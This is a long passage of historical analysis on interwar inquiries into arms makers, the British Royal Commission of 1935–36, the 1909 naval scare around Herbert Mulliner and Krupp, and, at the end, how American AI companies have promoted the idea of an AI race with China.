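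The lopsided figures are weaker evidence for this than they appear. Britain's navy controlled the Atlantic, so Germany could not have shipped home much of what it might have bought in New York and had little reason to borrow there. A neutral country that lent impartially to anyone able to use the money would still have lent mostly to the Allies. The bankers also suffered a defeat in November 1916, when the Federal Reserve Board, with Wilson's support, warned American banks and investors against unsecured short-term Allied debt, the kind Morgan had wanted to sell. The warning was a serious blow to Allied finance, and a president who was acting to protect the bank's position would hardly have backed it.

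Most historians give much more weight to German submarines. Germany restricted its submarine campaign in May 1916 after American protests, and for the next eight months the United States stayed at peace while large loans to the Allies continued. At the end of January 1917, Germany announced that its submarines would sink neutral and enemy ships around Britain and France without warning. Wilson broke off relations within days and asked Congress to declare war in April, after submarines had sunk American ships and the public had learned that Germany had offered Mexico an alliance. Historians also point to Wilson's own reasons, including his belief in neutral rights at sea and his wish to shape the peace settlement. The loans had not led to war while Germany held its submarines back, which is strong evidence against calling the war "inevitable".

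The loans could still have mattered, though. German commanders wanted to cut off Britain's supplies, many of which American credit helped pay for. If the United States had lent and sold much less, Germany might have had less to gain from attacking shipping, and fewer American ships might have been in danger. The loans would then have contributed to the war by influencing a decision in Berlin, even if no banker influenced one in Washington. This version of Nye's argument is more defensible, and it helps explain why Congress later restricted loans as well as arms sales to countries at war.

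### The attack on Wilson

The inquiry into America's entry into the war in 1917 led to the committee's end. In January 1936 Nye accused Wilson and his Secretary of State, Robert Lansing, both long dead, of having withheld information from Congress about secret treaties among the Allies. Democrats held two-thirds of the Senate, and many of them revered Wilson. Tom Connally of Texas called Nye a "historical ghoul", and Carter Glass of Virginia beat his desk until his knuckles bled. Two Democrats on the committee, Walter George and James Pope, threatened to resign, although both had already stopped attending regularly.

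Glass also chaired the Appropriations Committee, and said Nye had not produced a revelation worth $125,000, "or even 25 cents". The Senate cut off the committee's funding. The American Conservative adds that Roosevelt's administration had come to see Nye's popularity among Republicans as a threat in that year's presidential election, so loyalty to Wilson may not have been the only motive.

The quarrel ended the hearings in February, but the committee went on publishing what it had already collected. Five of its seven reports came out between April and June 1936, among them the U.S. Senate's *Report on War Department Bills S. 1716-S. 1722* (1936), on how to mobilise industry in wartime. The inquiry helped inspire three neutrality acts. In January 1937 the polling company Gallup found that 70 percent of Americans regretted their country's part in the First World War.

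### Show trial or serious study

Harry Truman, who had supported the inquiry as a new senator, later called it "pure demagoguery". Historians writing during the Cold War typically presented the inquiry as a naive isolationist search for evil arms dealers. Wiltz nevertheless wrote a full-length history of it, *In Search of Peace* (1963).

Matthew Ware Coulter argues in *The Senate Munitions Inquiry of the 1930s* that the inquiry should be taken seriously. He contends that it "did not belong to Senator Nye" and that its analysis of the economy was, with occasional lapses, more sophisticated than the merchants-of-death thesis. In his account, the senators were examining what people later called the military-industrial complex, including government agencies, banks and labour unions as well as companies. He also plays down the inquiry's link with isolationism. A reviewer in *The Journal of American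 History* found his argument about the committee's sophistication successful and the one about isolationism striking.

The committee's reports mostly support Coulter. The committee reached a unanimous finding that stopped short of its chairman's thesis, and it spent much effort on the War Department's part in foreign sales, which a show trial would not have done. The historian Christopher Capozzola, in the Carnegie Council's *The Living Legacy of WWI* (2018), says the investigation of how the country had mobilised for the First World War proved quite useful to the War Department in the Second. He tentatively draws the broader conclusion that such scrutiny helps the armed services.

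Nye's speeches give better support to the charge that the investigation was a show trial. In October 1934, about a month after the first witness appeared, he told a radio audience that the men testifying were "nothing more than international racketeers". The historian Robert Ferrell called the inquiry a "small investigation of several large topics". That seems fair to its work on the causes of war, which a few American firms' files could never have been enough to explain, but less fair to its work on bribery, licences and government help with exports, where the committee had the right documents and used them well.

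## The British Royal Commission, 1935–36

Letters made public at the Nye Committee's hearings in September 1934 embarrassed British firms too. Sir Charles Craven of Vickers had written several of them to Electric Boat, whose submarine designs Vickers built under licence. In October 1927 he told Electric Boat that Armstrongs, supposedly a rival bidder for Admiralty submarines, had "agreed to put in whatever price I tell them". The two British firms were discussing a merger at the time, which makes the arrangement less surprising, but Craven would still have set the prices that both firms submitted to the Admiralty.

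Ramsay MacDonald, the Prime Minister, told the Commons in April and June 1934 that a British inquiry would serve no useful purpose, but by November his government had changed its mind. Sir John Simon said the government could accept an inquiry into the case for a state monopoly, provided it did not become a "fishing inquiry" into every rumour about the trade. On 18 February 1935 MacDonald announced a Royal Commission on the Private Manufacture of and Trading in Arms, under Sir John Bankes, a retired judge aged 81.

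Viscount Halifax explained the decision to the House of Lords that March, in a debate recorded in Hansard's *Arms Inquiry*. He said the government recognised the strength of public feeling and the complexity of the subject, and wanted people to be able to reach an informed judgment. He thought many of them regarded preparation for war as "too high and too grave a thing" to leave to anyone but the state. The League of Nations Union, which campaigned for disarmament, was then canvassing the country in its Peace Ballot. More than ten million people took part, and 90 percent of them supported an international ban on making and selling arms for private profit.

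The government was also preparing to ask for more weapons when it announced the Commission. *Planning and Profits* (Miller, 2015) describes ministers who privately accepted that Britain's defences needed repair but feared the voters, after a by-election at Fulham in October 1933 turned a majority of more than 14,500 into a Labour majority of nearly 5,000. The government published its first White Paper on defence on 4 March 1935, two weeks after MacDonald announced the Commission. The timing may be a coincidence, but the government had an obvious reason to show that it took complaints about arms makers seriously.

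### Three tasks and few powers

The government asked the Commission whether it would be practicable and desirable to ban private arms manufacture and trade and create a state monopoly, either in Britain alone or together with other countries. It also asked the Commission to find ways of reducing the "grave objections" to private manufacture mentioned in the League Covenant, and to review British controls on arms exports.

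Unlike the Nye Committee, the Commission could not subpoena witnesses or put them on oath. Lord Marley, who opened the Lords debate, feared the inquiry would be a whitewash. Halifax replied that no recent Royal Commission had failed to get a witness it wanted, because refusing to appear would look so bad. He added that MacDonald had promised further help if Bankes needed it.

Halifax was largely right about attendance. Even John Ball, an arms dealer whose letters had caused a sensation in Washington, gave evidence in London despite being reluctant to appear. Obtaining documents was harder. Marley pointed out that the Americans had sent out between forty and fifty investigators, who took files before the firms could remove anything incriminating. Bankes had nothing similar, and the letters seized in the United States became a central part of the British inquiry.

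Miller's later work in business archives shows what the Commission may have missed as a result. From 1926 Britain's main warship builders belonged to a secret Warshipbuilders' Committee, which fixed prices. It had thirteen member companies for most of its existence, including Vickers-Armstrong, and gave them code names. Miller thinks the builders formed it to survive the lack of orders in the 1920s, but that by the 1930s it had become one of the most sophisticated profiteering groups of its day. One of his examples of price-fixing is for an aircraft carrier in 1935, the year the Commission began work. The Admiralty did not shut the cartel down until 1941. Investigators with access to the shipbuilders' files would have had a much better chance of finding it. Halifax had scolded Marley for reading sinister meanings into isolated letters, but Marley was closer to the truth about whether shipbuilders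 colluded.

### The case for abolition

The Commission held 22 public sessions. More than fifty organisations, representing over two million people, sent submissions in favour of a ban on private arms manufacture, according to Arming All Sides' *The Arms Trade on Trial*. Their witnesses gave quite different reasons for supporting it.

Part of the case against private arms makers was moral. David Lloyd George, who had been Minister of Munitions and then Prime Minister during the First World War, thought it wrong to profit from selling arms at all, whether or not the firms influenced governments. He also argued that rearmament doubles the value of arms shares and disarmament halves it. Other witnesses built on this to charge that firms create war scares to sell weapons. Lloyd George's figures, if right, show only that shareholders had a motive to favour rearmament.

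Philip Noel-Baker had more specific evidence about influence. In the late 1920s the aircraft maker Frederick Handley Page offered the Air League, a group that campaigned for British air power, £5,000 a year for two years. In return, the League had to appoint P. R. C. Groves, a well-known advocate of a larger air force, as secretary general and give him a free hand. Handley Page withdrew the offer after The Times reported it. Noel-Baker told the Commission that the League should publish its donors and have no connection with the aircraft industry. In its report, the Commission shared his concern that arms firms were using such groups for "indirect influence in favour of increased national armaments".

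It is harder to judge how much the money mattered. Craven told the Commission that Vickers-Armstrong had offered subscriptions to both the Navy League and the Air League, and that both had refused. His account can't be complete, because *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain* lists Vickers-Armstrong among the firms that funded the Air League directly. But both leagues turned down some money even though they were often short of it, and the same history concludes that neither was simply a mouthpiece for arms firms. Groves wanted a bigger air force before Handley Page offered to pay for him.

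The Union of Democratic Control, a left-wing group that campaigned on foreign policy, concentrated on loopholes in export licensing. Its witness Sir William Jowitt objected that the list of goods needing an export licence, or government permission to sell abroad, left out aircraft and raw chemicals usable in explosives. A firm could export a "commercial" aircraft and have guns fitted when it arrived. Jowitt thought only a complete ban on arms exports would stop this. Adding aircraft to the list would have been a narrower remedy, so his example is better evidence for stricter licensing than for abolition.

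Christopher Addison, another wartime Minister of Munitions, said private firms had been unable to produce enough arms for the war, and that output became sufficient only after the state took charge through the Ministry of Munitions in 1915. He wanted a Ministry of Supply to be the country's single arms manufacturer. McKinnon Wood, who had spent twenty years in aircraft research and development, also appeared for the Union of Democratic Control. He said private companies began their designs as trade secrets, which prevented uniformity, and that he was convinced they sold designs to foreign governments.

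Addison's argument did not depend on the merchants-of-death thesis, since arms makers could have been honest and still too slow. He wanted a state monopoly so that Britain could make more weapons when it had to, whereas the peace groups wanted one because they expected it to mean fewer weapons. Ordinary private firms did much of the mass production in the war he used as his example, so the rise in output is better evidence for state direction than for state ownership.

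Edgerton (2008), in *The British military-industrial complex in history*, also notes that most of the campaigners' evidence relied heavily on material from before 1914. He adds that advocates of nationalisation rarely paid enough attention to the arms industry the state already owned, which was the major producer of small arms for much of the century.

### The firms and Sir Maurice Hankey

Vickers sent its chairman Sir Herbert Lawrence, its managing director Craven, and its director of foreign contracts. They said that the company made most of its profit in peacetime and that the government, its main customer, controlled it well. Pierre du Pont had given the Nye Committee a similar answer, and neither answer addressed the charge about arms races.

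The arms makers' witnesses defended the industry poorly. Craven said Vickers's products were no more dangerous than any others, and that he had once nearly lost an eye to a Christmas cracker. Lawrence said people had sometimes exaggerated the sanctity of human life. Sir Harry McGowan, chairman of Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), admitted that his company had sold to both Japan and China during their conflict. The journalist J. A. Spender, one of the commissioners, later wrote that he had taken the scandals much less seriously before he heard the defence.

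Ball's business shows why a ban on private manufacture might have left some of the danger in place. His Soley Armament Company had a capital of only £500, but it was the sole dealer in the War Office's surplus small arms. In a letter of February 1934 he wrote that the stocks included 800,000 rifles and were worth about £6 million, and that selling a large block of them "could alter the political balance of power of the smaller States". He was trying to attract an American agent, so he may have been boasting. But many of the weapons were government property, and a state monopoly on manufacture would not by itself have stopped the state from selling them.

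The most important witness in defence of the arms industry was Sir Maurice Hankey, secretary to both the Cabinet and the Committee of Imperial Defence, the body that planned for war. Hankey detested disarmament and had worked against it at Geneva. He refused to admit any of the abuses the Commission had documented, and even saw advantages in selling arms to a future enemy. Germany's move into the Rhineland and a second defence White Paper, both in March 1936, interrupted the government's evidence, which resumed in May. By then the commissioners were considering whether to reorganise an industry the government urgently needed.

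Hankey told the commission that Britain had "no purely armament firms", because no company made only war material. This was a serious practical objection to nationalisation, since a government that bought a naval shipyard would also be buying a business that built liners and cargo ships. But his statement gave a misleading impression of how easily the firms could be replaced. A confidential official report of March 1933, which Miller reproduces, listed twelve companies that had made arms in 1914 and found that only Vickers could still take large orders of all kinds. Another official list from that month named Vickers-Armstrong as the only private maker of gun turrets for warships.

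In November 1934 officials warned that British yards were losing warship orders from Argentina, China and other countries to Italy. Foreign orders gave more workers experience of building warships, and the Admiralty believed it could not expand the navy rapidly without experienced workers. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the export trade, though the government could also have preserved skills by placing more orders itself. Officials repeatedly recommended small "educational orders" to do this, but according to Miller the government largely ignored their advice.

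### Was Britain the largest arms exporter?

The Communist Party opened its evidence by calling Britain "the largest world exporter of armaments" and therefore the main pillar of the arms traffic. Its leader, Harry Pollitt, relied mostly on League of Nations figures, which for this claim covered 1928 to 1932. He also named capitalists connected with arms firms, controversially including Bankes, who was chairing the hearing.

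Hankey worked hard to rebut the claim about exports. He calculated that Britain had only 11.1 percent of the trade in 1934, well behind France and Czechoslovakia. This figure depended on his using a later year than the Communists had and counting only exports to places outside the British Empire.

Edgerton applied Hankey's measure to the earlier years and found that Britain was the largest exporter in 1929, 1930 and 1931, with shares ranging from 19 to 28.1 percent. It fell behind France in 1932 and 1933, when the two countries together had almost half the world market. Hankey's number was not false, but he left out three years when Britain ranked first.

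Excluding the Empire probably also made a large difference. Marley had given the Lords a British share of 37.8 percent for 1931, from the League's statistical yearbook. On Hankey's measure, the share that year was at most 28.1 percent. Leaving out sales within the Empire is defensible for judging whether British firms were arming foreign rivals, but not for measuring the size of the British export trade.

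Both sides also used figures that left out warships and military aircraft, two of Britain's most important arms exports. With these included, Edgerton puts British arms exports at around £6 million in the late 1920s and early 1930s, of which about £2 million was military aircraft, engines and spares. He thinks including warships and military aircraft would probably have raised the British and French shares, and concludes that "the communists were right".

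They were right about Britain's rank, but their conclusion did not follow from it. A country can be the largest exporter without creating the demand for what it sells, and France and Czechoslovakia were ready to take over British customers. The figures matter more for the Commission's first task. On Hankey's measure, Britain had less than a third of the foreign market in its best years, so it could not have ended the trade by acting alone to prohibit private manufacture.

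### The report of October 1936

In a unanimous report, the commissioners rejected nationalisation but called for much more state control, including a body to direct the supply of arms. On 13 October, before the report was published, the Auckland Star's *Arms Inquiry* (1936) relayed an account from The Times, which understood that the report opposed nationalisation because it would require a special reserve of labour and might bring arms into party politics. The Commission wanted a minister to supervise contracts, stricter control of exports to what the newspaper called "semi-civilised countries", and a guarantee that the government would hear of new inventions offered to private manufacturers. It also wanted the government to take full control of munitions production and conscript capital immediately if war broke out.

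By this account the commissioners did not think private manufacture had led to "great abuse". Arming All Sides instead gives the impression that the firms' own evidence had convinced them that selling to both sides, corruption and war scares were inherent in the industry. Spender's remark supports this, but he was only one commissioner, writing later. The recommendations suggest a position between the two. The commissioners asked for a minister to watch over contracts, which suggests they saw something wrong, but they did not recommend abolishing the firms, so they presumably thought the abuses could be curbed. Hankey's insistence that confirming the abuses would harm national security also influenced them, according to Arming All Sides.

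Most of these proposals would have made Britain better at arming itself. The public had asked whether private firms endangered peace, but the commissioners mainly answered with a plan for organising production in case of war. They rejected Addison's case for state ownership but largely accepted his case for state direction.

### Hankey's White Paper

Simon presented the report to the Cabinet, which gave it to Hankey to decide what to do. Hankey dreaded a Ministry of Supply almost as much as nationalisation, and for three months he did nothing. On 19 January 1937 a member of parliament asked what action the government would take. Stanley Baldwin, by then Prime Minister, answered that the report was "still under Departmental examination" (Hansard, 1937).

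On 2 February Hankey gave the Cabinet a paper that omitted every recommendation that contradicted existing policy. The government published it almost word for word as a White Paper on 6 May, and The Times praised the decision as one that sensible and moderate people would respect. Britain did not create a Ministry of Supply until 1939.

The fullest study of the Commission, on which *Arming All Sides* draws heavily, is a 1994 article by the historian David Anderson. It presents the White Paper as the government's way of burying the report, because the call for a Ministry of Supply implicitly criticised how the government was rearming. Anderson's *The Ghost of Sir Richard Scott's Inquiry* compares the affair with the British arms-export inquiry of 1992–95. In both cases, he writes, a Conservative-led government set up an inquiry to deflect public criticism, and the inquiry then rebuked the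 government for lax control over arms sales abroad.

Packard (2009), in *Whitehall, industrial mobilisation and the private manufacture of armaments*, judges the government more kindly. He finds that British governments consistently put national interests ahead of the arms makers' interests and never had a specific policy to help the firms adjust to peace. Policymakers rarely accepted that the private trade was immoral, and they resisted the League's plans for comprehensive international controls, which they thought a far greater risk to British security. On this reading, Hankey defended private manufacture because he thought Britain needed it, and the firms had not bought the decision that benefited them.

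Nothing in the Commission's evidence shows that Vickers or ICI directed Hankey, and Packard's explanation works well for nationalisation and the League's controls. It works less well for the Ministry of Supply, which was meant to strengthen British defence. Miller argues that the officials who planned wartime supply were broadly effective, but that the Cabinet let them down by acting too late on shortages of guns, armour and skilled labour, which made British warships slower to build and more expensive than necessary. A Ministry of Supply in 1937 might not have ended those shortages, but Hankey's Cabinet paper left out the Commission's case for creating one.

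## Arms makers and alarm about rivals, 1906–1934

The Royal Commission also examined the most famous British case of an arms maker warning about a rival country. From 1906, Herbert Mulliner, the manager of the Coventry Ordnance Works, warned the government that Krupp was preparing to make naval guns on an enormous scale. In 1909, amid a public panic about German shipbuilding, Britain decided to build eight dreadnoughts, the newest and most powerful type of battleship, after ordering two the year before. Arming All Sides' *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare* calls the episode a "cooked up conspiracy" and puts Mulliner at the centre of it. In *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, the historian Matthew Seligmann examined the Admiralty's reports from those years and found that the Admiralty had better sources than Mulliner and trusted them more.

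### Mulliner's reports on Krupp

Three shipbuilding companies had set up the Coventry works in 1905 to compete with Armstrongs and Vickers, the navy's only suppliers of heavy guns. They planned to spend about £200,000 on a plant that could arm one battleship a year, according to Lloyd-Jones and Lewis in *Armaments Firms, the State Procurement System, and the Naval Industrial Complex*. The Admiralty preferred its two usual suppliers. In 1906 the Treasury made it invite bids from Coventry as well, but Coventry received no order for heavy gun mountings (the machinery that carries and turns the guns) until 1909. Mulliner therefore had a strong interest in a larger British navy.

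His first letter, dated 11 May 1906, reached the Admiralty through a general at the War Office. Someone later passed it to a London newspaper, and Press Association's *Armoury of the World* carried a version in June 1909. In that version, he wrote that Krupp's extensions would make possible an output "far in excess of the whole capacity of Britain". He thought Krupp was either preparing for immense future German needs or trying to capture most of the world's arms trade. The second possibility mainly threatened British exporters, so the letter was less one-sided than its reputation suggests.

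Krupp's capacity mattered because the guns and mountings of a dreadnought took longer to make than the hull. A country with plenty of shipyards couldn't build a large fleet quickly without an equally large ordnance industry.

The Admiralty treated Mulliner coolly. Captain Henry Jackson, who was in charge of the navy's ships and equipment, noted on Mulliner's letter that confirmation "from an unprejudiced source is desirable". The navy already had other evidence of the extensions. Rear Admiral John Jellicoe later wrote that it had known of them in 1905, while Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, told the Commons that it first knew early in 1906, according to the Press Association. Krupp's works at Essen were growing by about five acres a year, which would have been hard to hide, and the company often let foreign officers look round. In August 1907 the British naval attaché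 in Berlin, Philip Dumas, saw two huge workshops being built there, each with a floor of 22,000 square metres. When Mulliner wrote again in July 1908, the Director of Naval Intelligence remarked that his news only confirmed earlier reports.

### The scare of 1909

Krupp's growth alone did not cause a panic. According to Hansard, McKenna told an MP in March 1909 that the Admiralty had known about the expansion in the winter of 1907–08 but had seen no sign that Germany meant to build its ships ahead of schedule. That changed on 13 October 1908, when a Berlin newspaper reported that two battleships of the 1909 programme already had builders, about six months before the normal date. Dumas's successor, Herbert Heath, promptly confirmed the report.

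Dumas had heard that Germany was starting ships early to keep its yards busy during a slump, and he later recalled telling the Admiralty so in August. If he was right, the German shipbuilders' need for work helped set off a British arms programme, although nobody in the industry had to exaggerate a threat.

Officials in London feared that ships begun early would also be finished early. On 15 January 1909 the Sea Lords, the navy's senior admirals, signed a statement saying that the German acceleration was real, and let it be known that they would resign if ministers ignored them. McKenna owed his post largely to his reputation for cutting spending, but he asked for six dreadnoughts and then for eight. David Lloyd George, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, and Winston Churchill led the opposition in the Cabinet. Lloyd George called the evidence "contractors' gossip".

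During this quarrel, according to Arming All Sides, Mulliner met Admiral Charles Ottley on 24 February and the Prime Minister, H. H. Asquith, at 10 Downing Street on 3 March. The campaign group emphasises that Ottley worked for Armstrongs, but Lloyd-Jones and Lewis date his move to the company to 1913. In 1909 he was secretary to the Committee of Imperial Defence.

On 16 March McKenna asked the Commons for four dreadnoughts and the power to order four more if Germany sped up its shipbuilding. He estimated that Germany might have 13 in 1911 and 17 by April 1912, counting battle cruisers, which were fast ships with similar guns. Arthur Balfour, the Conservative leader, thought Germany could have 21 by April 1912 and refused to rule out 25 (Hansard). Another Conservative, George Wyndham, coined the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait".

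McKenna confirmed the second four ships in July, and the Commons approved them by 290 votes to 98. By then his argument had changed. Hansard's *Shipbuilding naval policy* records that he claimed only one case of a German ship laid down before its programme year and pointed to new Italian and Austrian plans for four large ships each.

### The German fleet in 1912

Germany had ten dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912 by Seligmann's count, while Arming All Sides gives nine. McKenna's figure of 17 was therefore at least 70 percent too high, and Balfour's 21 was more than double the true number. The 13 that British planners had expected before the scare was also too high.

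Mulliner's claims were partly true, since Krupp had expanded and Germany had placed orders early. At the end of March 1909 Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German naval ministry, admitted that two shipyards had received promises of contracts months ahead of time. He said this was only to get a better price. Arming All Sides goes too far in calling Mulliner's claims entirely false, though it cites Churchill's later admission that "there were no secret German Dreadnoughts".

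The British overestimated how quickly Germany could build ships. German yards took 36 to 40 months to complete a large ship, and neither of the two ships ordered early entered service early. The German navy kept changing its designs during construction, and the armour makers, led by Krupp, had a monopoly and delivered late. British officials saw superb workshops and concluded that they would produce ships quickly. Mulliner's letters, which were also about workshops, encouraged that mistake, but the Director of Naval Intelligence drew the same conclusion from his own attaché's reports.

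### Whether Mulliner changed the decision

Mulliner was certain that he had. In a letter to The Times that August, he said that the Admiralty had ignored his 1906 warning and that the government learned of the danger only when he went to it himself (summarised in Otago Witness, *Extensions at Krupp's*, 1909). In December he added that interviews with ministers and members of the Defence Committee in February had led the government to accept his conclusions (Gisborne Times, 1909). These letters embarrassed McKenna. In 1911 Lord Charles Beresford, an admiral and MP, asked him why the Admiralty had left the Cabinet uninformed for two and a half years. McKenna replied that Germany's capacity in November 1908 had not existed in May 1906 (Hansard, 1911).

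The dates suggest that Mulliner had little influence on the naval programme. The Sea Lords had made their stand in January, and Asquith got the Cabinet to agree to four ships, with four more in reserve, on 24 February, a week before the meeting in Downing Street. Mulliner's earlier interviews might still have influenced a wavering minister, and the Admiralty's files can't rule that out, because they mostly show what admirals believed. McKenna did tell the Commons that two years earlier nobody who knew Krupp would have thought it could equip eight battleships in a year, which was very close to what Mulliner had been saying. But McKenna could have taken this from his own intelligence staff, who had been saying much the same since July. Mulliner probably told ministers little that they weren't already hearing from the navy, and the programme would very likely have gone ahead without him.

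A different arms maker is more likely to have influenced the decision. Sir Trevor Dawson of Vickers was a former naval officer, which is presumably why the Admiralty trusted him. Britain had no secret service until the end of 1909, and the navy had only £500 a year for secret work, so the navy relied on Dawson to visit foreign yards, introduce agents and pass on what Vickers learned through its business. In late February 1909 he went to Germany to check Heath's reports. In Hamburg he found that the Blohm & Voss yard had laid down no warships beyond those the Admiralty knew about, though it seemed to be collecting material for another. The Schichau yard in Danzig refused to let him in, so he walked out on the ice in front of it and saw that work had begun on a battleship whose contract was not due until April.

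Vickers had at least as much to gain from a naval programme as Coventry did, but Dawson's reports seem to have been honest. He volunteered that Hamburg had no extra ships, which a dishonest salesman would hardly have done. His reports could still mislead, even when they were true. In June he told the Admiralty that Krupp was buying 1,020 tons of nickel for the second half of the year, roughly what all the main British arms firms together used in twelve months. The Admiralty took this as a sign of arms production on a scale that fitted an accelerated programme. McKenna confirmed the second four dreadnoughts less than six weeks later. Nobody has shown that the nickel report decided the matter, but in 1935 Sir Vincent Baddeley, a senior Admiralty official at the time of the scare, recalled that its most important sources had been the naval attaché and Dawson.

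In December 1908 a representative of the German arms company Ehrhardt told the British military attaché in Constantinople that Krupp, a German competitor, was equipping itself to prepare the parts of a fleet in secret, and that Germany would then suddenly begin enough battleships to equal Britain's whole navy. He may have believed this, or he may have wanted to damage Krupp.

### What Coventry and its rivals gained

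For several months Coventry gained almost nothing. In April 1909 McKenna said that the Admiralty had bought mountings for 12-inch guns only from Vickers and Armstrongs' Elswick works (Hansard). In July an MP complained that valuable plant at Coventry was standing idle, and McKenna offered only a trial order for guns. Less than two weeks later he announced that the Admiralty had invited Coventry to tender for up to five turrets, but he had still not given it an order (Hansard).

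According to Arming All Sides, the government could not be seen to reward a firm whose head had lobbied it so publicly, and Mulliner left with a generous payoff. His replacement was Rear Admiral Reginald Bacon, the first captain of HMS Dreadnought and more recently Director of Naval Ordnance. One of Coventry's directors predicted that Bacon would soon get the firm's delayed drawings through the Admiralty, and within a month the Admiralty had approved several of them.

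Coventry's naval work in hand rose from £83,332 in November 1908 to £1,117,333 in January 1912. Most of that increase must have come from the larger naval programme, but Bacon's connections explain Coventry's share of it better than Mulliner's warnings do. Even with this work, Coventry made a loss every year from 1908 to 1911, including £187,200 in 1911, because it produced so inefficiently. Net profits at the established suppliers grew between 1908 and 1913, roughly trebling at Vickers and doubling at Armstrongs.

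The scare may also have made the naval rivalry harder to settle. According to Arming All Sides, when Churchill, then in charge of the navy, proposed in 1912 that both countries stop building for a year, Tirpitz dismissed the idea as "another dishonest British manoeuvre, like the Mulliner scare". But Germany had already resisted limits. Asquith told the Commons in March 1909 that Germany had repeatedly and formally refused to tie its programme to Britain's, and had said it would build the same ships whether Britain built a hundred dreadnoughts or none.

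### Stories for the newspapers

Mulliner wrote to officials under his own name, while other arms makers tried to reach the public anonymously through newspapers.

In 1907 Deutsche Waffen- und Munitionsfabriken (DWM), a Berlin company that made machine guns, wrote to its agents in Paris asking them to get a false story into a leading newspaper, preferably Le Figaro. The story would say that the French army had decided to buy machine guns faster and double its order. Karl Liebknecht, a socialist deputy, revealed the letter in the German parliament in 1913. The letter is unusually good evidence of intent, because the company was inventing a French threat that could help it sell guns at home.

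The plan's effect is much less clear. Le Figaro apparently did not print the story as DWM had worded it. Writers in the 1930s claimed that French papers soon ran articles praising the French army's machine guns, that a German deputy quoted these in parliament, and that parliament then voted money for more guns. Even if events happened in that order, the German army had its own reasons to want machine guns after seeing what they did in the Russo-Japanese War, so the sequence alone doesn't prove that the plan led to any purchase.

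Du Pont's case concerns poison gas. Before the Washington Conference of 1921–22, which limited battleships and discussed chemical weapons, news stories from London and Paris gave Americans the impression that Britain and France were building large gas factories to match Germany's. According to the U.S. Senate report of 1936, the stories were designed to give that impression, and a du Pont agent wrote some of them under an assumed name. The senators did not say how many he wrote, and they admitted that their record of the companies' activities around the conference was incomplete.

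The main purpose was probably to win a tariff rather than to sell gas. American chemical companies had recently acquired German patents cheaply, and they were campaigning for high tariffs, arguing that the country needed a chemical industry for its defence. A foreign gas factory supported that argument. The conference did little about gas beyond repeating old declarations against its use, which suited the companies, but the committee didn't show that the stories had caused this. No government purchase has been traced to them either. The committee also found that most large industrial countries protected their chemical companies in the name of defence, so Congress might well have done the same without du Pont's agent.

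While a $617 million naval bill was before Congress, the president of the Bath Iron Works, a Maine shipyard that wanted warship orders, asked the owner of a newspaper chain to reprint a story about the danger of war with Japan. The New York Herald Tribune, which first published the story, had since thoroughly discredited its Chinese source in an editorial. The shipyard's president later thanked the owner for playing the story up, so he evidently got the coverage he wanted. However, the Senate's findings do not identify any member of Congress who changed a vote because of the story, or any ship that Bath built because of it.

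### Firms beside other sources of alarm

The highest forecasts in 1909 came from a politician, Balfour. His figure of 25 German dreadnoughts depended on assumptions about how many ships Germany would choose to begin, which no visitor to Krupp could have told him. The Admiralty's error was more damaging because ministers relied on its estimates, but Seligmann gives good reasons to think the error was sincere. Admirals who already distrusted Germany were readier to believe the worst, and needed less persuasion from an arms maker than critics of the trade supposed.

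Jackson's response to Mulliner's letter suggests why the newspaper campaigns were secret. He discounted the letter because he knew who had written it and what the writer wanted. Readers of an unsigned or falsely signed article could not do that. An interested source can still be right, as Mulliner was about Krupp's workshops and as AI companies may be when they warn about China, so knowing the motive is only a reason to look for a second source. The Admiralty did look for one, but it turned to Vickers, which was also an arms maker.

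Accurate news also contributed more to purchases than any of the planted stories can be shown to have done. In October 1908 the Berlin newspaper correctly reported the early orders, and the Admiralty based its case for eight dreadnoughts on those orders.

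## AI companies and the claim of a race with China

For almost a decade, leaders of American AI companies have warned their government about China while asking it for money, contracts or lighter regulation, much as Mulliner warned the Admiralty about Krupp when he needed orders. Their warnings are part of the race narrative, the claim that the United States and China are racing for AI supremacy and that the United States must win. In its most dramatic version, the race ends when one country builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) and gains a lead that its rival can never close. AGI means AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as people.

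### Where the narrative came from

In *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim trace how technology companies and investors have used the narrative of a race with China. Liu, a journalist, drew on the study for a long article in Transformer, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

Liu dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article in The Atlantic that compared the contest to the space race. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a scandal over Facebook users' data, said that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. Two years earlier he had been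 courting the Chinese government. Palantir and Scale AI, which both sell to the Pentagon, cited the same rivalry in arguing for a larger military AI budget.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, talk in Washington of a race with China increasingly concerned AGI. Some officials came to believe that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to build it would dominate permanently. They wanted to keep the best AI chips away from China. When Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, his advisers still spoke of a race but tended to measure victory by how much of the world used American technology. Companies and investors cited China to argue for faster data-centre construction, more government purchases of AI, access to copyrighted training data and weaker regulation.

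Liu's evidence is mostly public statements, such as advertisements, testimony and company submissions, along with reporting on who held which jobs and who funded whom. This is good evidence of who promoted the narrative, when, and what they wanted. It can't show that officials would have chosen differently if the companies had kept quiet, because that would require internal government papers. Like the interwar exposés, it is also poor evidence of how often such campaigns failed.

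Some of the researchers also have a stake in the debate. Hashim edits Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation with close links to Anthropic. Liu discloses this, and lists the foundation among the groups that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. Ó hÉigeartaigh had already taken a firm position in an essay called *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". His essay disputes that China is in this race, but accepts that AI might at some point allow the leading country to keep its advantage indefinitely.

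### What company leaders said, and what they wanted

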